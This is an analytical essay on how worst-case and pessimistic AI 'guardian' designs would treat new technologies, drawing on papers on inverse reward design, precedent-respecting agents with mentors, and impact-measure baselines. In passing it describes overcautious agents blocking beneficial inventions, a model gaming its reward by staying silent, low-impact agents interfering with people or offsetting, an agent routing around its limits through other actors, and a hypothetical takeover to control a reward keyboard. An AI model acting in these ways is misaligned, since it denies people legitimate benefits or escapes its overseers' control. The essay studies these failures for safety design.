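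Suppose a reform has two stages. In stage A the state publishes everyone's tax returns, and in stage B it gives people the right to delete the data that companies hold on them. The guardian has two hypotheses about what its designers mainly cared about. If it was privacy, A is worth −5 and B is worth +5. If it was open information, these values are reversed. The whole reform is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so its worst case is 0. If the guardian judges each stage separately, the worst case is −5 for each, or −10 in total.

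No hypothesis gives the reform a value of −10. The guardian gets this figure by assuming that people want privacy when it evaluates A and openness when it evaluates B. Adding each step's worst value can never give a higher total than the plan's worst total under a single hypothesis, so the step-by-step rule is at least as strict, and the gap can grow as the plan gets longer. A reform made of ten such pairs would score −100. This is a serious fault in a guardian of a society, because people often settle disputes by pairing a loss for one side with a gain, and the step-by-step rule counts the losses without the gains.

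Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust when they compared planning methods before their main experiment. They suspect this has to do with sampling. A robot that plans for the worst case at each step is safe if, for each type of terrain, at least one of its sampled hypotheses contains the worst case, whereas a robot that does so over a whole path needs a single sampled hypothesis to contain the worst case for every type at once.

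To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose there are three terrains, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of containing the worst case for each one. The robot's 100 samples will almost certainly include the worst case for every terrain, but there is only about a 10% chance that at least one sample contains all three. If this explanation is right, the step-by-step rule won because it made up for a crude approximation. A guardian with a better approximation would gain less from the rule and would still misjudge compromises.

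### Choosing where zero is

In the worked example, the status quo was worth 10 under every hypothesis, and this simplification determines the result. A real status quo has many features with uncertain weights, so its value will vary between hypotheses unless the designers hold it constant.

Designers have to choose a point of comparison because reward hypotheses have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every option under one hypothesis doesn't change which option is best under that hypothesis. Training can't determine the zero either, since a constant shift in the features leaves the posterior unchanged. An agent that maximizes expected reward makes the same choice after the shift, because the average of every option moves by the same amount. A worst-case agent may choose differently, because the shift can change which hypothesis is worst for an option.

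Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how far this can go with a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. Subtract φ₂ from both. Now a₂ is worth zero under every hypothesis, and a₁ is worth w·(φ₁ − φ₂). Worst-case planning chooses a₁ only if

min over w of w·(φ₁ − φ₂) > 0

which means that a₁ has to come out ahead under every hypothesis in the set. A single exception is enough for the agent to keep a₂. The parliament of old Poland had a similar rule, under which one deputy's veto could stop new laws, and in the eighteenth century it passed very few. The requirement also gets harder to meet as the set grows. If each hypothesis independently had a 90% chance of favouring a change, the chance that all of 50 hypotheses favoured it would be about 0.5%.

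The guardian protects whichever option the designers use as the point of comparison. Measured from the status quo, the new technology is worth −16, −1, 4, 9 or 24 under the guardian's five hypotheses. The lowest value is below zero, so the guardian keeps the status quo. Measured from the world with the technology, the old world is worth 16, 1, −4, −9 or −24 under the same hypotheses, with the same probabilities. The lowest value is again below zero, so the guardian keeps the technology.

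The 16 and the 24 are also the largest regrets in the table, because with two options, minimax regret measures each option against the other. It then picks the one whose worst shortfall is smaller, so neither option gets special protection.

### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to set the zero point. One gives the initial state a value of zero under every hypothesis, so the robot stays where it is, or tries to, when its hypotheses disagree strongly. For a guardian, the initial state would be the world on the day it took charge.

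*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that when a robot arrives somewhere people already live and act, they have already arranged the place to suit themselves. The state of the place therefore contains information about what they want, including things nobody thought to tell the robot. This is a good reason for a robot not to knock things over, but a weaker reason for a guardian to stop people from rearranging things themselves, because the present arrangement is evidence of what people want only if they have been free to change it. Even then, it mostly reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to arrange things.

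Another reference point is the average of the features that the agent collects in training when it follows the proxy. When in doubt, the agent tries to collect the same features again. This reference point worked best in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were so similar that the agent could usually find a path around the lava that resembled the paths it knew. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

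A guardian with this reference point would try to reproduce the world of its training. Suppose the new technology spread after training ended but before the guardian took charge. A guardian that measured from the initial state would leave the technology alone. One that measured from its training would compare the present with a world that lacked the technology. By that standard, the present would have a worst case of −16, so the guardian would try to undo the change if it had the power.

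Brown and colleagues offer a related option, in which the agent measures its plans against what a human demonstrator did. They cite research showing that this is more appropriate than measuring absolute performance when there is a good baseline. The driver who trained a delivery robot is probably a good baseline, but with a guardian, much of the disagreement would be about whether the world it was trained in was good enough to serve as one.

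The remaining reference point is more abstract. For each hypothesis, the agent subtracts

c(w) = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ

where ξ runs over every path it could take. The result is the log of the probability that a roughly rational planner with weights w would take the path in question. This corrects for the fact that some hypotheses make everything look good and others make everything look bad.

With only two options, c(w) is the log of exp(10) + exp(14 + w), which is close to the larger of 10 and 14 + w. Subtracting it gives roughly the negative of the regret. The worst case is about −16 for the technology and −24 for the status quo, so the guardian adopts the technology, as it would under minimax regret. This is the only one of the three reference points that leads the guardian to adopt the technology, and it performed worse than the training features in the comparison. But lava was again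 the only new thing on the test maps, so the comparison is poor evidence about which reference point a guardian should have.

### Would the guardian refuse to go back?

The example suggests checking any guardian that has refused a new technology or social form by asking whether the guardian would also have refused to give it up if the guardian had started in a world that already had it.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, devised a check of this kind for human judgement, aimed at people who think that a safe method of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. Such a person would almost certainly deny that lowering intelligence would be good. Together, these views imply that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This could be true, but only a few values of any quantity can have that property, so the person owes an explanation. Someone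 who has none probably favours the present level because it is the present one, which psychologists call status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will lower everyone's intelligence a little, but doctors can offset this exactly with a permanent treatment. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they were originally unless somebody puts it back. Nobody would want to put it back. If people are content to end up in the enhanced state this way, it is hard to see why they should have objected to going there directly. The question for the guardian resembles this version because it also concerns giving up a state that people have already reached.

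Humans do badly on such tests. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some without, could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the unreliable service with its lower rates. In the unreliable group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable service.

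A worst-case guardian that measures from its initial state behaves like both groups of customers. It refuses to enter the new world because that could be 16 worse, and if it starts there, it refuses to leave because the old world could be 24 worse. A guardian that uses the mean of the worst 40% behaves the same way once its designers move the zero to its starting state, and so does one that uses the standard-deviation penalty with c above 0.31. Guardians that use expected value or minimax regret choose the new world whichever world they start in.

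The test doesn't show that the new thing is good. It can just as easily reveal a guardian that protects something terrible. If a worst-case guardian took charge of a world with large stocks of nerve gas and used that world as its point of comparison, it would refuse to let anyone destroy the gas unless doing so was better under every one of its hypotheses.

A designer might have good answers to the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that switching costs can justify staying put, and they give the example of the United States' reluctance to adopt metric units. If the new world is better by 4 but the switching cost is 5 in either direction, a guardian is right to stay in whichever world it starts in. An assessor should therefore ask for the switching costs separately and run the test without them.

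Risk is a less convincing answer. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about consequences favours the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. In the worked example, the possible values of w cancel out and leave the known gain of 4, so by their standard the guardian should adopt. A defender of caution could reply that some risk aversion is right when the stakes are this high. That may be a reason to weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, but it doesn't explain why the weighing should depend on where the guardian started.

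Irreversibility is sometimes a reason to delay a new technology, provided that the guardian will learn something in the meantime. People can usually adopt next year what they refuse today, but they may be unable to get rid of a technology once it has spread. Some refusals are also irreversible, since nobody can later give a medicine to the patients who died without it.

### When the guardian would take the pot of gold

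Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid potentially good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as lava. The robot has no more information about gold than about lava, so the worst case for both is as bad as the prior allows.

It would take the gold if no plausible weight were bad enough to outweigh the known gain. This is why a guardian would allow the new drug described earlier once the floor on its unseen feature was −5 instead of −9. The guardian in the worked example would also adopt the technology if the status quo were bad enough. If a plague lowered the status quo to −10, a worst case of −6 would be an improvement. So a worst-case guardian might refuse a medicine in ordinary times but permit it in an emergency.

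A smaller trial wouldn't change the guardian's decision, at least if rewards are linear. At a tenth of the scale, the known gain falls from 4 to 0.4 and the worst loss from 20 to 2, so the guardian refuses the trial for the same reason it refused the full-scale version.

The worst-case rule is particularly hard on inventions with many unfamiliar aspects. Suppose the technology brings ten unseen features instead of one, each independently and equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. In the worst case all ten are bad, so the guardian scores the technology at 14 − 10 = 4 and refuses it, although the chance of this outcome is less than one in a thousand. Good and bad features tend to offset each other, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 3.2. A guardian that subtracted one standard deviation would score the technology at 10.8 and adopt it.

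Even a guardian that has to accept something new may choose badly between two new things. For example, two untried vaccines might have the same known effects and one unseen feature each, worth −20 or +100 in the first vaccine and −20 or −10 in the second. The worst case is the same for both, so a guardian that compares only worst cases has no reason to pick the first vaccine, although its better outcome is 110 higher than the second's.

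Comparing options directly can avoid such ties. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how to pick a good answer from several that a language model has produced. Its procedure learns to judge which of two answers is better, then runs a tournament among the candidates. But its guarantee assumes that people have already marked many answers from the same model as good or bad, and that the model has some fixed minimum chance of giving a good answer to each question. The guardian would have no such record for a vaccine unlike any earlier one.

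## Setting the level of pessimism: a guarantee against unprecedented acts and its price

How a worst-case guardian behaves depends on which hypotheses it takes seriously. In the worked example, it considered five and refused a technology because of two of them. Michael Cohen (michaelcohen, whose forum post Shah commented on) and Marcus Hutter proposed a design in which a single number controls this choice. They prove in the full paper that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make a given thing happen. This result applies to good and bad events alike, so it is a strong reason to expect a guardian to resist novelty by default.

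### One number for pessimism

The IRD agent is uncertain only about which reward its designer wanted, while the agent that Cohen and Hutter describe is also uncertain about how the world works. It has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe after an action and how much reward it will receive. Two models might both predict that a vaccine works but differ on whether permitting it will be rewarded.

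The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by probability and keeps them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, the pessimism level. It then finds each plan's lowest expected return under any of the kept models, counting later rewards less than earlier ones, and chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

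Suppose a guardian must decide whether to permit a new crop, and has four world-models with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. In that order, the models' predicted returns are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 from permitting the new crop, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 from keeping the old crops. With β = 0.85, the guardian considers only the two most probable models. The worst-case return is then 0.8 with the new crop and 0.6 with the old ones, so it permits the new crop. With β = 0.95, it considers the three most probable models, and the worst-case returns are 0.3 and 0.5, so it refuses.

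The agent also has a mentor, which can be a human or a policy the designers already trust. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible reward.

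### The guarantee and why it holds

Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. It concerns any event E that one of the agent's actions could complete, such as "everyone is probably about to be dead", an example from Cohen's post. As long as E has never happened, the agent will not take an action that makes it happen, so only the mentor can set the precedent. This holds for the agent's whole lifetime with a probability of at least

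1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior probability. The constant c_E is the ratio w(μ_E) / w(μ), where the cut-off model μ_E is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

If c_E = 0.001 and w(μ) = 0.5, the designers can hold the chance of failure to 1% by making 1 − β no larger than 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, so β has to be at least 0.999995. The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior probability of the cut-off model, here 0.0005. The share of belief that the agent ignores, 1 − β, can be at most a hundredth of that.

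The proof works because no observation can count against the cut-off model before E happens. Until then, both models give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio between the models' own probabilities stays at c_E. If the cut-off model's probability is above 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because the models it leaves out have a total probability below that. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan if one has a worst case above zero, and otherwise the mentor takes over.

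The guarantee can fail if misleading observations lower the probability of the true model and therefore of the cut-off model. In the example, the true model's probability would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.005 before the agent could drop the cut-off model. By Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair bets, the chance of a fall this large ever happening is at most 1 in 100.

The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the catastrophe they fear, so that the agent's models include one that can detect it. They don't have to define the catastrophe itself.

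### A first cure looks like a first catastrophe

The proof holds whether or not E is bad. For example, E could be "the guardian permits a cure for Alzheimer's disease". The cut-off model then predicts that the cure will do well in every trial and that all reward will end once the guardian issues the permit. This is absurd, but excellent trial results can't count against the cut-off model, because it predicted them too. With β = 0.999995, the guarantee against the cure is as strong as the guarantee against a catastrophe with the same c_E.

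This is stricter than the worst-case rule in the earlier example, where a plague could make the guardian accept a risky technology. No benefit is large enough to offset a model in which reward stays at its minimum forever. If some familiar act has a worst case above zero, the guardian will choose it over the cure.

The designers also can't choose a β that guards only against catastrophes. A β high enough to guard against one event also guards against every event with a larger c_E. Suppose c_E is 0.001 for releasing a pathogen that spreads for a year without symptoms, and 0.01 for permitting a national election in which 12-year-olds can vote. If the designers choose β to keep the chance that the guardian releases the pathogen at or below 1%, they also keep the chance that it permits the election on its own initiative at or below 0.1%, perhaps without having considered that possibility.

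Guarding against complicated events requires a β much closer to 1. A common prior in this branch of theory halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program. If describing E took ten extra bits, c_E would be about 0.001, as in the example. If it took a hundred, c_E would be about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 1 − β would have to be around 4 × 10⁻³³. A realistic catastrophe could easily take more than a hundred bits to describe, and many good things would be simpler to describe.

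However, the guarantee can cover only a limited number of events at once. In the example, the true model has half the prior probability, which leaves at most half for all the cut-off models together. Each cut-off model needs a prior probability of at least 0.0005 to guarantee the 1% bound, so the guarantee can cover at most 1,000 distinct events. The theorem doesn't determine how the guardian treats other new things.

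A thousand events could still cover a great deal, because one event can be very broad. For example, "the guardian permits a medicine that is not on today's register" covers every future medicine until the mentor permits one. Even then, "the guardian permits a second such medicine" has still never happened.

### How many precedents are enough

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) analyses such repetitions for a simpler successor to the 2020 agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L. The agent maximizes ordinary expected value. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

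If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower. With L = 1,999, a one in a thousand chance of that outcome is enough for the mentor to take over. Even a guardian that maximizes expected value can therefore be very conservative if its designers set the lowest imaginable reward far below the usual ones.

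Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the agent causes E for the nth time without the mentor, then

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, C is a fixed constant, and the logarithm is to base 2. If the right-hand side were 1,000, the smallest n satisfying the condition would be 37, so the mentor would have to permit 36 new medicines before the guardian could permit one by itself.

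Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, and that it can't achieve unprecedented results that require abilities its mentors lack. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that those mentors are safe. They also note that an agent in an unknown environment needs additional modelling assumptions to tell opportunities from dangers. A designer can't supply those assumptions by adjusting β or L.

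### What the agent can still do

A corollary that Cohen and Hutter title "Change is useless" extends the theorem from single acts to long-term plans. They call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if the agent could cause it in some future and still have a worst-case value above zero. An event that has never happened fails this test with the same probability as in the theorem. The agent therefore has no incentive to pursue it as a means to something else.

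Pessimism removes some dangerous incentives. Cohen imagines an agent that is unsure whether its rewards depend on how satisfied its human operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that believed strongly enough in the keyboard hypothesis might take over the world to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses will expect a takeover to leave the operators unsatisfied, so it works to please them instead. Cohen suspects that this takes a much lower β than the theorem would need to rule out human extinction. A moderate β might therefore prevent some dangerous behaviour without blocking every unprecedented act, though this argument is informal.

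The same corollary removes useful incentives. A guardian would have no reason to work toward the first fusion power station, even if cheap electricity would help with all its other goals.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent still collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among its models. Their coin-flip example shows that it can do better. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, because both choices have precedents and it is free to prefer the better one.

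The example also shows how precedents can arise by accident. Suppose an outside observer becoming 99% certain that the choices favour heads would be unprecedented. Under the agent's policy, this is nevertheless bound to happen eventually. For a very pessimistic agent, that can be consistent with the guarantee against unprecedented acts only if the mentor usually makes the choice that convinces the observer. The agent brings the observer close to 99% certainty, then avoids the last step or hands control to the mentor, who innocently tosses heads. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise the general problem that a mentor they trust not to cause a bad event still inherits whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created.

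Whether the agent would outperform a human mentor in complicated settings is an open question. As a rough guide for β = 0.99, Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and they hesitantly answer "very often". A guardian might use such patterns to find better ways to distribute existing vaccines. But with β = 0.999995, by the same guide, the only patterns it could count on using would be those at least 99.9995% likely to be real, and people may have missed few of those.

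### Whether new precedents dry up

If the guardian relies on its mentor to set precedents, progress depends on how often the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter proved in 2020 that the chance of consulting the mentor approaches zero. Shah summarises this as consulting the mentor finitely many times, but the proof doesn't establish that. The result allows a chance of 1/t² at step t, which would make the expected number of consultations less than two over all time, but it also allows a chance of 1/t, which would make the expected number about 14 in the first million steps, and that number would keep growing without limit.

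In the newer design, Ebtekar and Cohen fix a schedule for handing control to a mentor. At step t, unless a mentor is already in charge, the agent hands over control with probability t^(−1/3). Each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The table gives approximate figures for γ = 0.99.

| Step | Chance of handing over | Length of the mentor's turn | Mentor's share of steps |
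|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 steps | 4% |

So precedents would become rarer but would not stop. How soon this matters depends on how long each step takes. A guardian that took one step an hour would reach its millionth step after 114 years, with mentors still making most of the decisions. One that took a million steps a second would reach its trillionth in under twelve days.

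These turns also come at random times, so they may not come when an inventor has something ready. The mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls too low, but Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of such steps over the agent's lifetime is at most L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w(μ)). For L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, this bound is about 139,000 steps.

The world keeps producing simple new events. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets and still constantly meet unprecedented road conditions. Training a guardian on a longer history would therefore do little to make the future familiar to it.

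### Whether anyone could build it

Nobody can run the 2020 agent except with a very simple set of models, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that their agent isn't computable at all. The 2020 guarantee also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. This is a mild assumption if the agent considers every computable world, but a practical guardian would have to consider far fewer. If the true world isn't among them, w(μ) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

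Cohen himself doubts that the agent would be useful at a level of pessimism that made people confident in its safety. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and it may never become much better than a human. Shah adds that it might end up always deferring to the mentor. The passage of time alone could cause this. Reaching the millionth step, for example, is an unprecedented event that will happen whatever the agent does. If the agent keeps a model in which all reward ends at that step, every plan's worst-case reward is zero when the step arrives, so the mentor has to take over. There are more such steps when β is higher.

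Shah compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Both are meant to prevent catastrophes without anyone having to specify what people value. Shah thinks it is unclear whether any such method can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. This objection is especially serious for a guardian, because people would want it to allow some very large changes.

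One way to reduce this drawback would be to keep an ordinary agent close to human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues found a weakness in this approach when they trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher. The teacher earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and a limit on its total departure from the original model was supposed to keep its behaviour reasonable. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and silence counted as neutral. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the version with the looser limit 88.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues explain that a model of human behaviour can't confidently rule out simple actions in unfamiliar situations, so an agent can exploit those actions.

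Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. For each action, it takes the lowest probability given by any of its leading models of the human, and it asks for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance that the human would permit a new medicine and another gives 10%, with refusal making up the rest. The imitator permits it with probability 10%, refuses with probability 40%, and asks with probability 50%. So when the models disagree about something new, the imitator largely asks for help, which is better for a guardian than refusing automatically. But Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate this imitator well. They think a collection of separately trained models may be a step towards one, but hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

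*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) instead puts an upper limit on the probability of harm. For each theory, it multiplies the theory's current probability by the chance of harm if the theory is true. It then divides the largest result by δ times the true theory's prior probability, where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With δ = 0.01 and a prior of 0.5, a theory that has a probability of 0.1% and predicts harm with certainty would give a limit of 20%. A guardian could permit new things for which this limit was low, so it would not reject them just for being new. But a theory that predicts harm after the first cure would be as hard to refute in advance as the cut-off model.

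Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor and can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. A guardian that abstained would still block anyone who needed its permission. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to choosing among a language model's answers, a much smaller task than acting as a guardian.

Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish. Designers could try this with existing AI systems, but they would have to decide which of the adversary's objections to dismiss, since it could always object that a new medicine will cause harm once the first patient takes it.

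## Checking how the guardian treats novelty that other people create

The precedent theorem limits what an agent does itself, but a guardian will mostly deal with what people do. Inventors will produce new medicines, citizens will try new kinds of family, and the guardian will decide whether to step in. An agent that avoids novel states need not stop anyone else from creating them. The Lavaland robot goes around lava, but nothing in the rules Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it would make it stop Alice from walking into lava.

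Whether a guardian's caution extends to other people depends on what its score covers and what it compares the score with. The papers on cautious agents don't cover this case for an agent with power over other people's inventions, so the three designs below and their verdicts are deductions from the published rules, not experimental results.

### Three guardians with the same doubts

Suppose an inventor is about to release something new, and the guardian can block the release or allow it. Let φ(start) be the features of the world on the day the guardian took charge, φ(release) the features if the invention is released, and φ(block) the features if the guardian blocks it. All three guardians have the same reward hypotheses and plan for the worst case. Assume for now that nothing else has changed since the guardian took charge and that blocking leaves no trace, so φ(block) equals φ(start).

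A starting-world guardian values the whole state of the world and gives the starting world a value of zero. Blocking then scores 0, and letting the release go ahead scores

min over w of w·(φ(release) − φ(start))

Under the unanimity requirement described earlier, this guardian blocks someone else's invention unless every hypothesis favours it. The score depends only on the state of the world, so an unfamiliar vaccine counts the same whether the guardian or a stranger made it.

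A no-intervention guardian also values the whole world, but it gives a value of zero to whatever would happen if it did nothing. Since the inventor would then go ahead, the release scores 0 and blocking scores

min over w of w·(φ(block) − φ(release))

This guardian blocks the invention only if blocking is better under every hypothesis, so it allows the invention if the invention is good under even one hypothesis, however improbable.

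The no-intervention guardian therefore lets through unprecedented dangers as well as benefits. It blocks something only if the known harm is greater than the best plausible gain from the unfamiliar part. Suppose a new pathogen's known effects are worth −6, and its shell contains an odd protein that never appeared in the guardian's training, with a weight anywhere between −9 and 9. In the best case the pathogen is worth +3, so the guardian allows the release. Its training didn't rule out that the designers would have valued the protein highly, even though nobody has any reason to think they would have.

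Lowering the prior's maximum weight would help in this case. With a maximum of 5, the pathogen is worth −1 at best, so the guardian blocks it. But a low maximum also makes the guardian block inventions whose costs are known and whose benefits are of an entirely new kind. Designers of a no-intervention guardian have to set the prior's maximum as carefully as designers of a starting-world guardian set its minimum.

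An own-acts guardian is unsure only about its own actions. Its score includes features such as "the guardian has released an unfamiliar organism" but not what other people release. It won't introduce anything new, but its caution gives it no reason to stop anyone else from doing so. It might still stop a pathogen if its proxy reward favors enforcing an existing ban and a routine inspection is enough. If no existing ban covers the pathogen, or if stopping it would take an unfamiliar kind of action, the guardian does nothing.

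An own-acts guardian could also get around its restraint by acting through others. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on agents that change the world as little as possible, discusses agents whose designers limit only what the agent itself can do. Such an agent may escape the limit by building a second agent or persuading a human to act for it. Likewise, the guardian could talk a government into carrying out an unprecedented project that would increase the guardian's proxy reward.

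Cohen and Hutter's agent may not behave like an own-acts guardian, even though their theorem covers only events that the agent's own actions complete. They define an event by the history of actions and observations leading up to it, so an event can include something a stranger does. In the cut-off model, all reward ends after the event, whoever was responsible. Suppose the event is "someone has released a certain gene therapy", and the guardian expects a return of 0.6 if the therapy is released and 0.5 if it blocks the therapy. The cut-off model lowers the first figure to about 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the guardian blocks the therapy.

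An inventor can avoid being stopped by releasing the therapy before the guardian can act. If the rewards continue after the release, the cut-off model's prediction was false, and the guardian discards that model. The therapy then has a precedent that the mentor didn't set. A guardian of this type would therefore be most restrictive toward inventors who announce their plans.

### Why a starting-world guardian would stagnate

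A starting-world guardian would allow any invention whose known gains exceed the worst plausible loss. These are mostly improvements on existing things, such as a cheaper version of a familiar drug. The more original an invention is, the larger its known gains have to be, but people usually know least about the gains from the most original inventions.

Waiting doesn't solve this, because the guardian's doubts come from gaps in its training and don't shrink as time passes. By blocking an invention, the guardian also prevents the experience from which its designers might have learned how much they liked the result. Even if people learned that the invention was good, the guardian would need a way to use that information, and the basic version of IRD doesn't include one.

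As in the earlier example, the point of comparison would not matter if the guardians maximized expected value or minimized their largest regret. If they plan for the worst case, the designers have to decide in advance whether doubt counts for or against the inventor.

### Three cases

The following cases differ in how far they go beyond human experience. The first would be a medical advance, the second a technology that changes family life, and the third a new legal status for beings that may never exist.

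| Case | Familiar features | Absent features | Features that come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gene therapy that lengthens healthy life | Less disease, more years of life, the cost of treatment | People who live to 150 | Being old and being frail |
| Artificial wombs | Babies who survive, the risks of pregnancy | A whole pregnancy outside a body | Having a child and someone being pregnant |
| Citizenship for copied digital minds | Voting, taxes, giving rights to a new group | Minds on computers, copies of a person | One person, one body and one vote |

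History offers closer precedents for artificial wombs than for copied people. Surrogacy has already separated a child's genetic mother from the woman who gives birth, and incubators keep some premature babies alive through what would have been the last weeks of pregnancy. If the designers included such cases in training, the guardian would have less doubt about artificial wombs. Identical twins are the closest precedent for copied people, but they share only genes, not memories, so the guardian could learn little from them about whether each copy should have a vote.

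To compare the guardians, suppose that the known effects of the three changes are worth 8, 3 and −2, in the order of the table, and that the unfamiliar parts could add or subtract up to 9, 18 and 27. These figures are invented, but they reflect that each change is further from experience than the one before. Suppose also that the own-acts guardian's proxy reward gives it no incentive to stop these changes.

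| Case | Value compared with the starting world | Starting-world guardian | No-intervention guardian | Own-acts guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy | −1 to 17 | Blocks | Allows | Won't offer it, leaves clinics alone |
| Artificial wombs | −15 to 21 | Blocks | Allows | Won't provide them, leaves hospitals alone |
| Citizenship for copies | −29 to 25 | Blocks | Allows | Won't register copies, leaves parliaments alone |

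Each guardian treats all three cases alike, although the cases are very different. The gene therapy could be worth 17 and would do little harm even in the worst case, but the starting-world guardian still blocks it. It would allow the therapy only if the known benefits were worth more than 9.

The no-intervention guardian allows citizenship for copies even though the known effects are slightly negative and the worst case is very bad. Whoever owned enough computers could make a million copies of one loyal voter before an election. This guardian would step in only if the known effects were worse than −27. Blocking citizenship also has a moral risk, since the copies might be people with as good a claim to a vote as anyone. If they already existed without rights when a starting-world guardian took charge, it would protect their exclusion as part of the starting world.

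None of the three would work well as a guardian. The starting-world guardian would stop a dangerous pathogen, but it would stop the gene therapy for the same reason. The other two would allow the gene therapy but could also allow the pathogen.

### How low-impact agents came to interfere with people

Researchers who study impact measures have met a version of this problem in experiments. An agent with an impact measure maximizes

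task reward − c · (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where c sets how much the distance matters. The designers have to choose the baseline. The parallel with a guardian isn't exact, because these agents penalise change as such and don't have to doubt what people want, but the baseline has the same role as the guardian's point of comparison.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests several baselines in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, so its task gives it no reason to do so.

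When the baseline was the starting state, two kinds of penalty made the agent take the sushi away. One penalised the agent for losing the ability to reach other states, and the other for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the agent was penalised equally for irreversible changes whoever made them. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, agents with either penalty scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the interference came from the penalties, which were meant to make the agent safer.

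*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports the same result with a pallet moving towards a person. It compared seven agents, including one without any penalty. Only the agent whose penalty measured change from the starting state intervened to stop the pallet. Both experiments used very small simulated grids, and Krakovna and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept. Still, the reason for the interference is clear from the formula and doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

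Krakovna and colleagues also expect interference from Shah and colleagues' method, which treats the state of a house as evidence of what its occupants want. The method uses the starting state as its baseline, so it may work badly where people are still changing things. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline from the rest of their review because "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world".

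The usual alternative is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With some of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so each moment it stayed intact counted as a departure from the baseline.

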